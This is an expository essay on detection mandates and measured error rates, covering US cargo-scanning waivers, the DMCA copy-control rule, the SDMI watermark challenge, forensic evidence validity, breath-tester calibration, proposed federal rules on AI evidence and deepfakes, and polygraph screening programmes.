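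In August 2007, two months before the department had to have the trial running, a law based on the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission required all US-bound containers to be scanned before they left a foreign port, starting no later than 1 July 2012. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* allows the Secretary to postpone that date by two years, and to renew the postponement for two years at a time, by certifying to Congress that at least two of six conditions exist. These include a lack of suitable systems, a false alarm rate too high for the supply chain, a lack of space for the systems at ports, and significant disruption to trade from scanning.

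Congress was right to list false alarms. About ten million containers arrived by sea each year, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant investigating about 100,000 of them annually. Smuggled nuclear weapons are so rare that almost every alarm would have been false.

The trial began at Port Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortés in Honduras and Southampton in Britain, and the department later tried scanning at some busier ports. GAO reported in 2009 that the three original ports had scanned between 54% and 86% of their US-bound containers, although they handled only a small share of the traffic. At the larger ports the department could not sustain a rate above 5%. These rates do not measure how often a scanner would have found a weapon, so the trial left the accuracy of the equipment almost as uncertain as before.

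Well before the deadline, Secretary of Homeland Security Janet Napolitano said of the requirement, "We at this point are not going to insist on that." Security Magazine's *US No Longer Mandating 100 Percent Screening of Cargo Containers* reports that she preferred a "layered approach". The argument for targeting is that using shipping data to select suspicious containers is likely to raise the base rate of real targets among those scanned, so each alarm deserves more attention. But a smuggler who can make a shipment look ordinary may avoid the scanner, a gap that universal scanning would close.

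On 2 May 2012 Napolitano formally postponed the deadline. In her letter to Congress, she cited the harm to trade and the lack of space at foreign ports, according to American Shipper's *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, renewed the postponement in 2014, and later secretaries did the same. The law sets no limit on renewals, and most containers still sail for the United States unscanned.

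The waiver clause in the 2007 law spared ports from installing equipment that would have blocked them. But it also let the secretary of homeland security suspend the scanning requirement without publishing error rates, and it gave nobody a reason to measure them. The 1990 Act had allowed a mandate only after testing, so the FAA and the manufacturers had to find out how well their machines worked. Under the 2007 law the department could wait, and the mandate remained law but unmet, like the overdue standard for drunk-driver sensors.

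### Copy control for video recorders

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, best known for its ban on breaking the digital locks that protect films and music, also contains a detection mandate that names a specific technology. Drafters of AI marking laws have avoided this approach. Since April 2000, Section 1201(k) of the copyright title of the U.S. Code has prohibited the sale of most analogue video cassette recorders unless they conform to "automatic gain control copy control technology".

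One company, Macrovision, supplied this technology to film studios. It adds pulses to a part of the video signal that televisions do not display. A recorder's automatic gain control, which adjusts the strength of the incoming signal, responds as if the picture were much stronger and turns the level down too far, so the copy comes out dim and unstable. Manufacturers could defeat the system by building recorders that did not react to the pulses, so the Act made the reaction compulsory. In return, it limited what copyright owners could protect this way, so that people could still tape ordinary broadcast television.

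Unlike the neutron machine, the copy protection was a mature product that had protected video tapes since the 1980s. The mandate's weak point was its scope, because every category of recorder it listed was analogue. Congress anticipated some changes in the market, and required Betamax recorders to comply only once sales reached 1,000 in a year, and 8mm recorders other than camcorders only at 20,000. But the mandate did not cover recorders that stored television on a hard disk, which had gone on sale in 1999, before the rule took effect. In 2005 two members of the House introduced a bill that would have required digital devices to comply with two further named technologies, one of them a watermark, but it never passed. Funai, the last known manufacturer of VHS recorders, stopped making them in 2016.

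Section 1201(k) remains in force but has almost nothing left to regulate. It set no review date and gave no agency the power to substitute another technology, so only a new act could have kept it useful. These omissions did little harm because the recorders disappeared along with the need for the rule. A law that names a technology would do more harm if people kept buying the device after the detector had stopped working, because manufacturers would still have to fit the detector.

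### The audio-watermark challenge

Record companies wanted something similar for digital music. They had joined electronics and computer firms to form the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which planned to hide watermarks in recordings and have compliant players check for them. Before choosing a watermark, SDMI invited the public to attack the candidates, a sensible step that Congress had not required for any copy-control technology. The challenge opened in September 2000 and lasted about three weeks.

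Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a group that took part in the challenge with colleagues from Rice University and elsewhere. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) describes a test of four watermarks and two other security technologies for which the consortium supplied no documentation. Even so, the group announced in October 2000 that it had defeated all four watermarks within the challenge period. The consortium disputed how complete the success was, but the conditions favoured the defenders, since attackers on the open market would have had unlimited time and players to test their results on.

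According to a post on Slashdot, anyone who wanted the cash prize had to keep the results secret, and Felten's group declined it. The researchers planned to present their paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that on 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, the consortium's secretary and counsel, warned the group that publishing its findings could expose it to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. On 26 April Felten read a statement at the workshop withdrawing the paper.

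The threat mattered beyond this one paper, because only people who attack a watermark can show how easy it is to remove. If a statute makes their findings risky to publish, the first people to learn of a weakness will be those who don't intend to publish it. Researchers who now attack AI watermarks depend on the same freedom to publish.

Felten's group asked a federal court in June to confirm its right to publish. The recording industry said it had never meant to sue, and the court later dismissed the case. In August 2001 Scott Craver presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington, which Felten called a partial victory, according to IT World Canada. The consortium had already suspended its work in May, when it announced that its members could not agree on any of the proposed technologies. No law required the watermarks, so manufacturers were free to build players without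 them.

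## Error rates in forensic evidence, 1993–2026

In June 1993, three months before the FAA published its certification standards for baggage scanners, the Supreme Court gave federal judges a similar role in checking scientific evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the parents of two children born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for morning sickness. Lower courts had excluded the parents' experts under the general acceptance rule from *Frye*. *Daubert* held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced that rule. Judges now had to decide whether an expert's method was scientifically valid and relevant to the facts in dispute.

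The Court suggested that judges consider whether a method had been tested and peer reviewed, how widely scientists accepted it, its "known or potential rate of error", and whether any standards controlled its use. It cited an earlier ruling that had surveyed the error rates of voice spectrograms, pictures of speech that analysts used to identify speakers. But the Court set no maximum error rate and called the inquiry flexible, so a judge could admit a method whose error rate nobody had measured if other considerations favoured it.

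In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to all expert testimony. The case involved an expert who claimed to recognise a defective tyre largely by look and feel. After the ruling, fingerprint and firearms examiners could no longer avoid questions about reliability by calling their work a craft. A 2000 amendment added these requirements to Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts.

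Many judges nevertheless left doubts about an expert's method for the jury to weigh. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal rules, gives this as the reason for amending Rule 702 in 2023. The party offering an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements on facts, methods and their application. In its note on the amendment, the committee advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible, and forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty for subjective methods.

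Unlike detection mandates, rules of evidence permit a method's use without requiring it. No rule obliges police to have a bullet compared with a gun, and a jury may disbelieve the examiner who compared it. When a method's error rate is unknown, Rule 702 in theory keeps the evidence out until somebody shows that the method is reliable, whereas a detection mandate keeps a device in use until somebody proves it faulty. In practice, judges often admitted a method because earlier judges had, and the burden of proof gradually shifted back to the defendant.

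### The reviews of 2009 and 2016

DNA analysis did more than *Daubert* to expose errors in forensic evidence. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), recounts the history. Courts first hailed DNA evidence as infallible, but early laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring a match, and in 1989 a New York court excluded it. Scientists then rebuilt the method, and it became reliable enough to check other forensic methods. By 2016, DNA re-examination had exonerated 342 defendants, many of them convicted partly on testimony about hair, bullets or bite marks.

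In 2002 the FBI ran DNA tests on hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope and found that 11% came from different people. A later review of transcripts found scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where FBI hair evidence had helped incriminate a defendant at trial. The FBI also made a fingerprint error in 2004, when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a print from the Madrid train bombings. An international committee attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already suspects.

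In 2009 the National Research Council concluded in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person with high certainty. Pattern-comparison methods, including bite mark and firearms analysis, reached juries without meaningful validation or measured error rates. The council recommended that Congress create an independent agency to run the necessary research, but Congress did not.

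PCAST's report turned this criticism into a two-part test. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have measured its repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy and found them adequate for its intended use. "Validity as applied" requires that the examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. Researchers can check each step when a computer or a fixed procedure does the comparing, but not when an examiner decides by eye. PCAST therefore asked that examiners' judgments be tested in black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know.

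By this test, the council found clear evidence for fingerprints and for DNA from one person or a simple mixture. For complex DNA mixtures, it found evidence only for some types of sample. Firearms analysis had a single well-designed study, which was not enough to show that others could reproduce the result. The council found no supporting studies for bite marks, shoeprints or microscopic hair comparison.

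Bite-mark analysis cannot reliably identify a biter, because forensic dentists disagree even on whether they have enough evidence to tell if an injury is a human bite. In a study that PCAST reviewed, 38 certified forensic dentists looked at photographs of 100 injuries and first answered that question for each one. They were unanimous in only four cases.

### What a few errors can prove

Fingerprint comparison had the best evidence of any of these methods. In the FBI-backed study *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), 169 examiners each examined about 100 pairs of prints. Each pair had one print of the kind found at crime scenes and one clean impression from a known finger. Examiners first judged whether the crime-scene print was good enough to compare, then declared a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Among 4,083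 usable comparisons of prints from different fingers, they declared six false matches, about 0.1%. Among 5,969 usable comparisons of prints from the same finger, they wrongly excluded 450, or 7.5%.

Six errors are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and another set of examiners might have made three or twelve. PCAST therefore wanted jurors to hear an upper bound, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results. For example, if examiners compared 100 pairs of prints from different fingers and made no errors, the 95% upper bound would be about 3%. With a true false positive rate of 3%, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is about 5% (0.97^100), and a higher rate would make it even less likely. In general, with no errors in n comparisons, the bound is roughly 3/n.

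The same reasoning works when there are errors. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, which reduced the 4,083 comparisons to 3,628, and calculated an upper bound of one false match in 306. At that rate, examiners would make about 12 errors in 3,628 comparisons on average, and six or fewer only about 5% of the time.

Another fingerprint study, by the Miami-Dade police, found a much higher error rate, with 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons and an upper bound of one in 18. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, noted that PCAST wanted jurors to hear that figure too. But 35 of the 42 looked like clerical errors, and without them the bound falls to one in 73. Clerical errors can also lead to convictions, so there is some reason to count them, though a second examiner would probably catch them more often than real misjudgements. David Kaye, a scholar of law and statistics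 who writes Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016), published several critiques of PCAST's estimates, including one on a fingerprint error rate that he called "ridiculous" (his quotation marks).

These bounds also assume that every comparison carries the same independent chance of error, but examiners differ in accuracy. *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches of an automated fingerprint identification system* (Hicklin et al., 2025) tested 156 examiners on prints of the sort that computer searches return. About 0.2% of responses to prints from different people were false matches, but one examiner made most of them. The average therefore overstates the error rate of most examiners and greatly understates that examiner's. A defendant needs to know the error rate of the examiner in the case, which few laboratories measure.

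Even when the false positive rate is very low, the reliability of a declared match depends on how likely it was, before the comparison, that the suspect left the print. In the 2011 study, examiners declared a match for 61% of usable pairs that really did match. If other evidence puts the prior chance at 50%, a declared match is correct 99.8% of the time. If the police found the suspect by searching a database and the prior chance was one in 1,000, a declared match is correct only 29% of the time. Even 29% is too high, because a database search, like the one that led the FBI to Mayfield, picks out the most similar prints among millions, and those are the ones most likely to mislead an examiner.

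### The "inconclusive" answer

Examiners who are unsure can answer "inconclusive," and researchers can count that answer as correct, leave it out, or count it as an error. The choice between the first two hardly affects the error rate for fingerprints, but it does for firearms.

The one firearms study that PCAST considered well designed came from the Ames Laboratory, a federal research centre in Iowa. In 2014 the laboratory asked 218 examiners to compare cartridge cases, which carry marks from the gun that fired them. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) was a larger study that also covered bullets. All the figures below are for samples from different sources.

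| | Fingerprints, 2011 | Cartridge cases, 2014 | Bullets, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,083 | 2,178 | 2,842 |
| False matches | 6 | 22 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 455 | 735 | 1,861 |
| False positive rate, inconclusives counted as correct | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| False positive rate, inconclusives left out | 0.17% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Error rate, inconclusives counted as errors | 11% | 35% | 66% |

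PCAST left out inconclusive answers and reported an upper bound of one in 46 on the error rate for the cartridge cases. It reasoned that jurors mostly hear about conclusive answers, so the rate should describe those. Examiners reply that "inconclusive" is often the right answer, because a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks to decide, and some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun of the same make and model based on fine marks alone.

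Both arguments are reasonable, but neither addresses the bigger problem that volunteers in a black-box study know they are being tested. Nobody seeking an arrest is waiting for their answer, and they can answer "inconclusive" without consequence. If examiners in real cases declared a match for one in 50 of the bullet pairs that the volunteers left undecided, there would be 37 more false matches, and the false-match rate would rise from 0.7% to 2.0%.

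Many earlier studies gave examiners a closed set of samples that included the true source of every questioned bullet, so they only had to find the best fit. PCAST (2017), in an addendum to its report, calculated that such designs had underestimated the false positive and inconclusive rates more than a hundredfold. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons* that none of the studies, including the later ones, could establish the method's validity, because of problems such as unrepresentative volunteers and missing answers.

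### Replies from prosecutors and examiners

The Department of Justice responded on the day PCAST published its report, saying that the council had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria, and that this discredited the evaluation. PCAST asked for the studies and received 26 written responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already read. In late December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

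Practitioners objected less to black-box studies than to the claim that only such studies could validate a method. They pointed to research showing that patterns vary enormously from one person or gun to another, to examiners' long experience, and to certification and training. PCAST answered that a method can have all of this support and still give wrong answers. Two fingers may never share a print, but an examiner with a smudged fragment of one can still confuse them. Some fingerprint specialists compared themselves to doctors, who rely on judgement to treat patients when trials are lacking. PCAST replied that a patient consents to treatment and benefits from it.

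A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that spending on black-box studies would leave less money for finding out how examiners reach their decisions, which researchers need to know to replace subjective comparison with measurement. PCAST agreed for methods that had already passed black-box studies, such as fingerprint comparison, but not for methods with no measured error rate. Hair comparison specialists conceded that their method had no measured error rate but denied that this made their discipline "any less scientific".

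Prosecutors' objections were mostly about authority. The National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the constitutional role of the courts, according to the index of commentary on Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law. In its *Response to Forensic Science in Federal Criminal Courts* (2016), the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories complained that PCAST's report put disciplines "in common use today" in an unfavourable light. PCAST had said that admissibility was for judges alone, but it had also said that an examiner's declaration of similarity has no probative value without an error rate, which leaves judges little to decide. Prosecutors could fairly answer that a firearms examiner with a 2% false positive rate still gives a jury useful evidence, as long as the jury is told the rate.

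### What the courts did

The reviews sometimes ended a practice. In 2004 the National Research Council found no adequate basis for matching bullets by the chemistry of their lead, and the FBI stopped using the technique the following year. The laboratory made that decision itself, and judges have been slower to act.

*Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, 2023) reviews more than a hundred rulings and finds that judges did not become noticeably more sceptical after *Daubert* itself, but have done so in recent years, as scientists' criticism accumulated. Most of the sceptical judges have limited what examiners may say instead of excluding their testimony. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), for example, Maryland's highest court held by four votes to three that an examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the studies did not show that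 examiners could reliably link bullets to a particular gun in real cases. An examiner could still testify that the marks were consistent with the gun. It is unclear how much this change of wording helps the defendant, because a juror may take "consistent with" to mean a match.

Precedent can protect a forensic method for a long time, as it has with bite-mark evidence. In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended a moratorium on such evidence, and in 2023 the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology also found that it lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. No federal rule bans bite-mark evidence. In 2017 the Justice Department let its advisory body on forensic standards, the National Commission on Forensic Science, expire. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 may make federal judges stricter, but state courts, which try most violent crime, follow their own rules.

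### Breath testers and their upkeep

Breath testing comes much closer to a detection mandate. Every state has an implied consent law, under which a driver arrested for drunk driving must take a chemical test or risk losing their licence. States also make it an offence to drive at or above a set blood alcohol level, usually 0.08%. Unlike a fingerprint, the instrument's reading can therefore establish the crime by itself.

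Most evidential breath testers shine infrared light through a sample of breath. Alcohol absorbs particular wavelengths, so the instrument calculates the concentration from how much light gets through. It then converts this to a blood level by assuming blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies from person to person, which matters most for drivers close to the limit. Measurement error is easier to study than error in an examiner's judgement, because a technician can test gas of known concentration and compare the reading.

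NHTSA tests models against known samples and publishes those that pass in its Conforming Products List, which many states use when choosing equipment. As with the FAA's baggage scanners, approval covers a model and does not show whether a particular unit still works properly years later. States therefore require regular calibration, and typically a check against a known sample with each test.

Massachusetts had approved the Alcotest 9510 for breath testing, and the state's Office of Alcohol Testing was responsible for certifying each unit every year. In *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, defendants in many cases joined to challenge the results. Judge Robert Brennan ruled in February 2017 that the instrument could produce reliable readings, but that the office had no written protocol for calibrating it until September 2014. He barred prosecutors from using results from units certified before then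 unless they could prove that the calibration in the particular case was sound. The office was later found to have withheld more than 400 worksheets recording failed or incomplete calibrations. The state dismissed the office's head, and Brennan extended the exclusion.

In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) the state's highest court went further, holding that the office's misconduct tainted every Alcotest 9510 result from June 2011 to 18 April 2019. The court let people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted based on those results seek to reopen their cases. About 27,000 people were affected. After a similar failure in New Jersey, that state's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that more than 20,000 breath tests were inadmissible because a state police sergeant had skipped a temperature check during calibration.

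Neither court needed to find that the readings were wrong, and most of them may have been right. Nobody could tell which were accurate because the calibration records were missing, hidden or false. The calibration requirement was important because it gave defendants a written duty to enforce and records to demand, but it helped them slowly. Some drivers had pleaded guilty ten years earlier, when the printed reading seemed impossible to challenge.

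### Machine-generated evidence and alleged deepfakes

A technician can be called to court about a breath test, but some software's conclusions might reach a jury with nobody to explain them. For example, an officer who only ran the software might present a facial recognition match. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent more than three years on this problem. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on such software, but does not clearly apply when there is no expert.

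The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707. The original version would have applied Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert if they would apply to the same opinion from a human witness. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public had until 16 February 2026 to respond, and the committee found the comments mixed but helpful.

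The American Bar Association called proposed Rule 707 redundant because existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply is convincing on current law, but a rule that describes how to do without an expert might still encourage lawyers to try. Other commenters thought there was no problem yet to solve, but the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases.

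In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to meet some of these objections. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It also requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side notice.

The draft note is the closest that federal rules have come to PCAST's test. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether its training data represent the population involved. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can show from validation studies that the process has a low error rate. Like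 *Daubert*, the note gives no figure for "low".

Under Rule 901, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and a witness who recognises the scene is usually enough. The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) would change this for alleged deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. Someone who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to present sufficient evidence to support that finding. If they succeed, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

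Courts already apply something like the first step. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction that rested partly on a video of a man sexually abusing a sleeping woman. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, reports that the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, though police never found the device that made the recording. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that this video was one. A rule that excluded evidence on a bare allegation would let any defendant challenge any recording.

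A defendant facing a good fake may have no evidence of fabrication except a denial and the output of a detector. The detector is an AI system whose error rates on that kind of recording may be unknown, and a jury should hear its result only if it satisfies Rule 702. However, most of the rules of evidence do not bind a judge making a preliminary ruling, so the judge might rely on an unvalidated detector to decide whether to admit a video even though the jury could never hear of the detector. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier doubt that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic. In their abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they argue that the rules tacitly assume this ability.

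The committee has held Rule 901(c) in reserve because few courts have yet had to deal with deepfake evidence. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, released on 25 March 2026 according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, only 15 of 931 federal judges reported a deepfake dispute. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that number alongside OpenAI's warning that judges may have no reliable means of detection. The survey is weak evidence that fakes are rare, because it counts only challenges and nobody challenges a fake they don't suspect.

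Both drafts went to a symposium planned for October 2026 to consider whether the rules are necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid complaints about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if officials revive the project, Rule 707 could not take effect before the second half of 2029.

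## Compulsory polygraph screening, 1998–2026

Rule 707 of the American military courts, which is unrelated to the draft federal rule on AI evidence, excludes all polygraph results. President George H. W. Bush adopted it in 1991, after a military appeals court ruled that defendants could try to introduce favourable results. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant for Air Force drug investigators, challenged the rule. The investigators had asked him for a urine sample and given him a polygraph test before the urine results came back. The examiner saw no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs since joining the Air Force, but the sample contained methamphetamine. Scheffer told the court-martial that he must have taken the drug unknowingly, and wanted to introduce the polygraph result as support.

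In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), eight Supreme Court justices upheld a military rule barring polygraph evidence from courts-martial. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable", since published estimates of its accuracy ran from 87% down to little better than a coin toss. Scheffer had pointed out that the Defense Department routinely tested its own people. The Court replied in a footnote that those tests were mostly for screening staff and had less severe consequences than evidence in a criminal trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three others agreed with the outcome but saw "much inconsistency" in a government that used the polygraph to make vital security decisions while telling the Court how inaccurate it was.

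The footnote is right that losing a job is less serious than going to prison. But the evidence on accuracy favoured the opposite arrangement, since the 1983 review had found some support for the polygraph in criminal investigations and none in screening.

### The order to test nuclear scientists

In 1998 intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from American laboratories, and suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for unlawfully keeping classified information. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, had until then used the polygraph only to investigate particular incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department began screening about 800 people in high-risk programmes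 in March 1999, and that autumn Congress made screening a legal duty and extended it to about 13,000. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said in December that testing 800 would be enough, but the next year Congress added staff with access to a further category of restricted intelligence.

Many of the laboratories' scientists objected that the test had no sound scientific basis. In November 2000 the department commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. In December 2001, before the review was finished, Congress ordered the department to write new polygraph rules that took account of it. Congress left the department free to change the programme but assumed that it would keep one.

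### What the 2003 review measured

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), the academy's committee pooled 57 studies covering 3,681 examinations, 3,099 in laboratories and 582 in real investigations. For each set of results, it calculated the probability that a randomly chosen liar would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller. This accuracy index does not depend on how strict the examiner's pass mark is, and it equals 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect accuracy. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field, and the middle half of all the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Among studies in which about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars detected ranged from 43% to 100%.

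The committee thought that even these figures overstated the test's accuracy. The laboratory subjects were mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers, who took the test during or soon after a mock crime and had little to lose if the examiner caught them. Polygraph practitioners argue that real suspects have more to fear and so react more clearly. But an innocent person who fears a false accusation may react just as strongly, and the committee found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for the practitioners' claim. It also noted that medical diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials.

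Evidence on screening was scarcer still. Only four studies met the committee's minimum standards, and all used staged lies. One, from the Defense Department's own polygraph institute, tested the procedure that the Department of Energy used and produced an accuracy index of 0.90. Examiners caught about 85% of the liars and cleared about 78% of the truthful. But the researchers had told liars to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, while truthful people who failed were questioned further and could be dropped from the study if an innocent explanation for their reactions emerged. This removed some of the false positives. The only results from real screening came from a weaker study of 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, where the index was 0.81.

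Later research has not settled the argument. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed newer studies in response to practitioners' claims of at least 90% accuracy. It concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the 2003 findings still held.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To illustrate the difficulty of screening, the committee imagined a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than any real screening programme was likely to reach. In its model, the scores of liars and truth-tellers form two bell curves of equal width, and an index of 0.90 puts their centres about 1.8 standard deviations apart. An agency can't change that distance, but it can choose the score at which people fail. A cut-off one standard deviation above the average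 truth-teller fails about 80% of liars and 16% of truth-tellers. Raising it to about 2.65 standard deviations fails 20% of liars and 0.4% of truth-tellers.

| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Total errors | 1,600 | 47 |

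The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that trusted every employee without testing would classify 99.9% correctly. At the sensitive setting, the agency would have to investigate about 200 loyal people for each spy it found. Doctors who screen for rare diseases face a similar problem, but they can usually follow a cheap test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test.

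The low base rate of security risks among the people tested limits how much better technology would help. The committee found about 1,000 times as many false positives for each liar caught when one person in 1,000 is a security risk as when half are. Nobody knows the base rate of spies in security agencies, though the committee thought it was certainly far below 1%. Disclosures of classified information, including careless talk to a spouse, are probably much more common than spying, so a test aimed at leaks would produce fewer false positives for each liar caught.

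The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for any federal agency to rely on it for screening. It also observed that the Department of Energy, the Defense Department and the FBI reported so few failures that their tests must have missed most of the people who lied.

### How the Department of Energy responded

In April 2003 the Department of Energy proposed to keep its polygraph screening program unchanged. The energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, cited military operations in Iraq and the war on terrorism. Most public comments were critical, as were the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, both from New Mexico, where Los Alamos is located. In September Abraham's deputy told Congress that he had recommended reducing the number of people subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

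The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence evaluation regulations* (2006) replaced routine polygraph tests with a review of each person's security file. The department can test only people whose files suggest undisclosed foreign ties, people whose work with another agency requires a test, people on loan to an agency that asks for one, people it picks at random, and people involved in a specific incident. It expected to give between 2,000 and 2,500 tests in 2006–2007.

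Most public comments on this rule opposed mandatory screening, and some asked the department to abandon the polygraph entirely. The department replied that it had no power to do so, because Congress had known about the scientific controversy when it ordered a new polygraph programme. The scientific review led to a cut of about nine-tenths in testing after four years, but only Congress could repeal the mandate. The rule still applied in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. No one can lose access to secrets because of a bad result alone, but someone who refuses a test after a specific incident normally loses it.

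Other agencies made no comparable cut. The Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008 and began hiring outside contractors to run the tests.

### Applicants to the border agency

Congress soon created another mandate with the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, which gave US Customs and Border Protection two years to start polygraph testing every applicant for a law enforcement job. The agency had hired so quickly that the Border Patrol roughly doubled in size within a few years, and officials feared that smuggling organisations were placing recruits in it. In 2009 the agency had tested fewer than 15% of applicants, and it told senators that about 60% of those tested had proved unsuitable. Supporters of the bill took this figure as a reason to test everyone, but a test that wrongly fails many honest applicants would also produce a high failure rate, and nobody had measured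 how many of the 60% were honest.

The failure rate stayed high. The Associated Press reported in January 2017 that about two-thirds of the agency's applicants failed, compared with an average of 28% at eight other law enforcement agencies. The agency said its standards were strict and the tests had produced admissions of serious crimes. Both may be true, but neither explains why its applicants would be more than twice as dishonest as other police applicants.

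A 2017 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general suggests that pre-test interviews exposed some of the wrongdoing that the polygraph is usually credited with detecting. Between 2013 and 2016, Customs and Border Protection spent about $5.1 million on more than 2,300 polygraph tests of applicants who had already admitted to significant wrongdoing in those interviews. As vacancies accumulated, Congress let the agency waive the test for some veterans with high-level clearances, and the agency adopted a shorter procedure. Neither change required it to find out how often honest applicants failed.

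### Released offenders in Britain

*The Limits of the Polygraph*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that the test was spreading to new forensic and "quasi-forensic" uses that had even less scientific support than its use in criminal trials. One of the largest of these uses is the supervision of released sex offenders. American probation services had tested offenders this way for years before England and Wales tried it, first with volunteers and then as a legal requirement.

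In the voluntary trial, which covered ten probation areas in the 2000s, fewer than half of the eligible offenders agreed to take part. The odds that a tested offender would disclose something relevant to treatment or supervision were 14 times those for an untested one. However, offenders who volunteer for a polygraph test may also be more willing to talk.

The Offender Management Act 2007 allowed the government to make polygraph testing a condition of release, and a compulsory pilot ran in the East and West Midlands from 2009 to 2011. Researchers at the University of Kent used probation officers' reports to compare 332 offenders in the pilot areas with 303 under ordinary supervision elsewhere. About 77% of the tested offenders made at least one relevant disclosure, against 51% of the others. The odds ratio was about three, a substantial effect but far smaller than the one in the voluntary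 trial.

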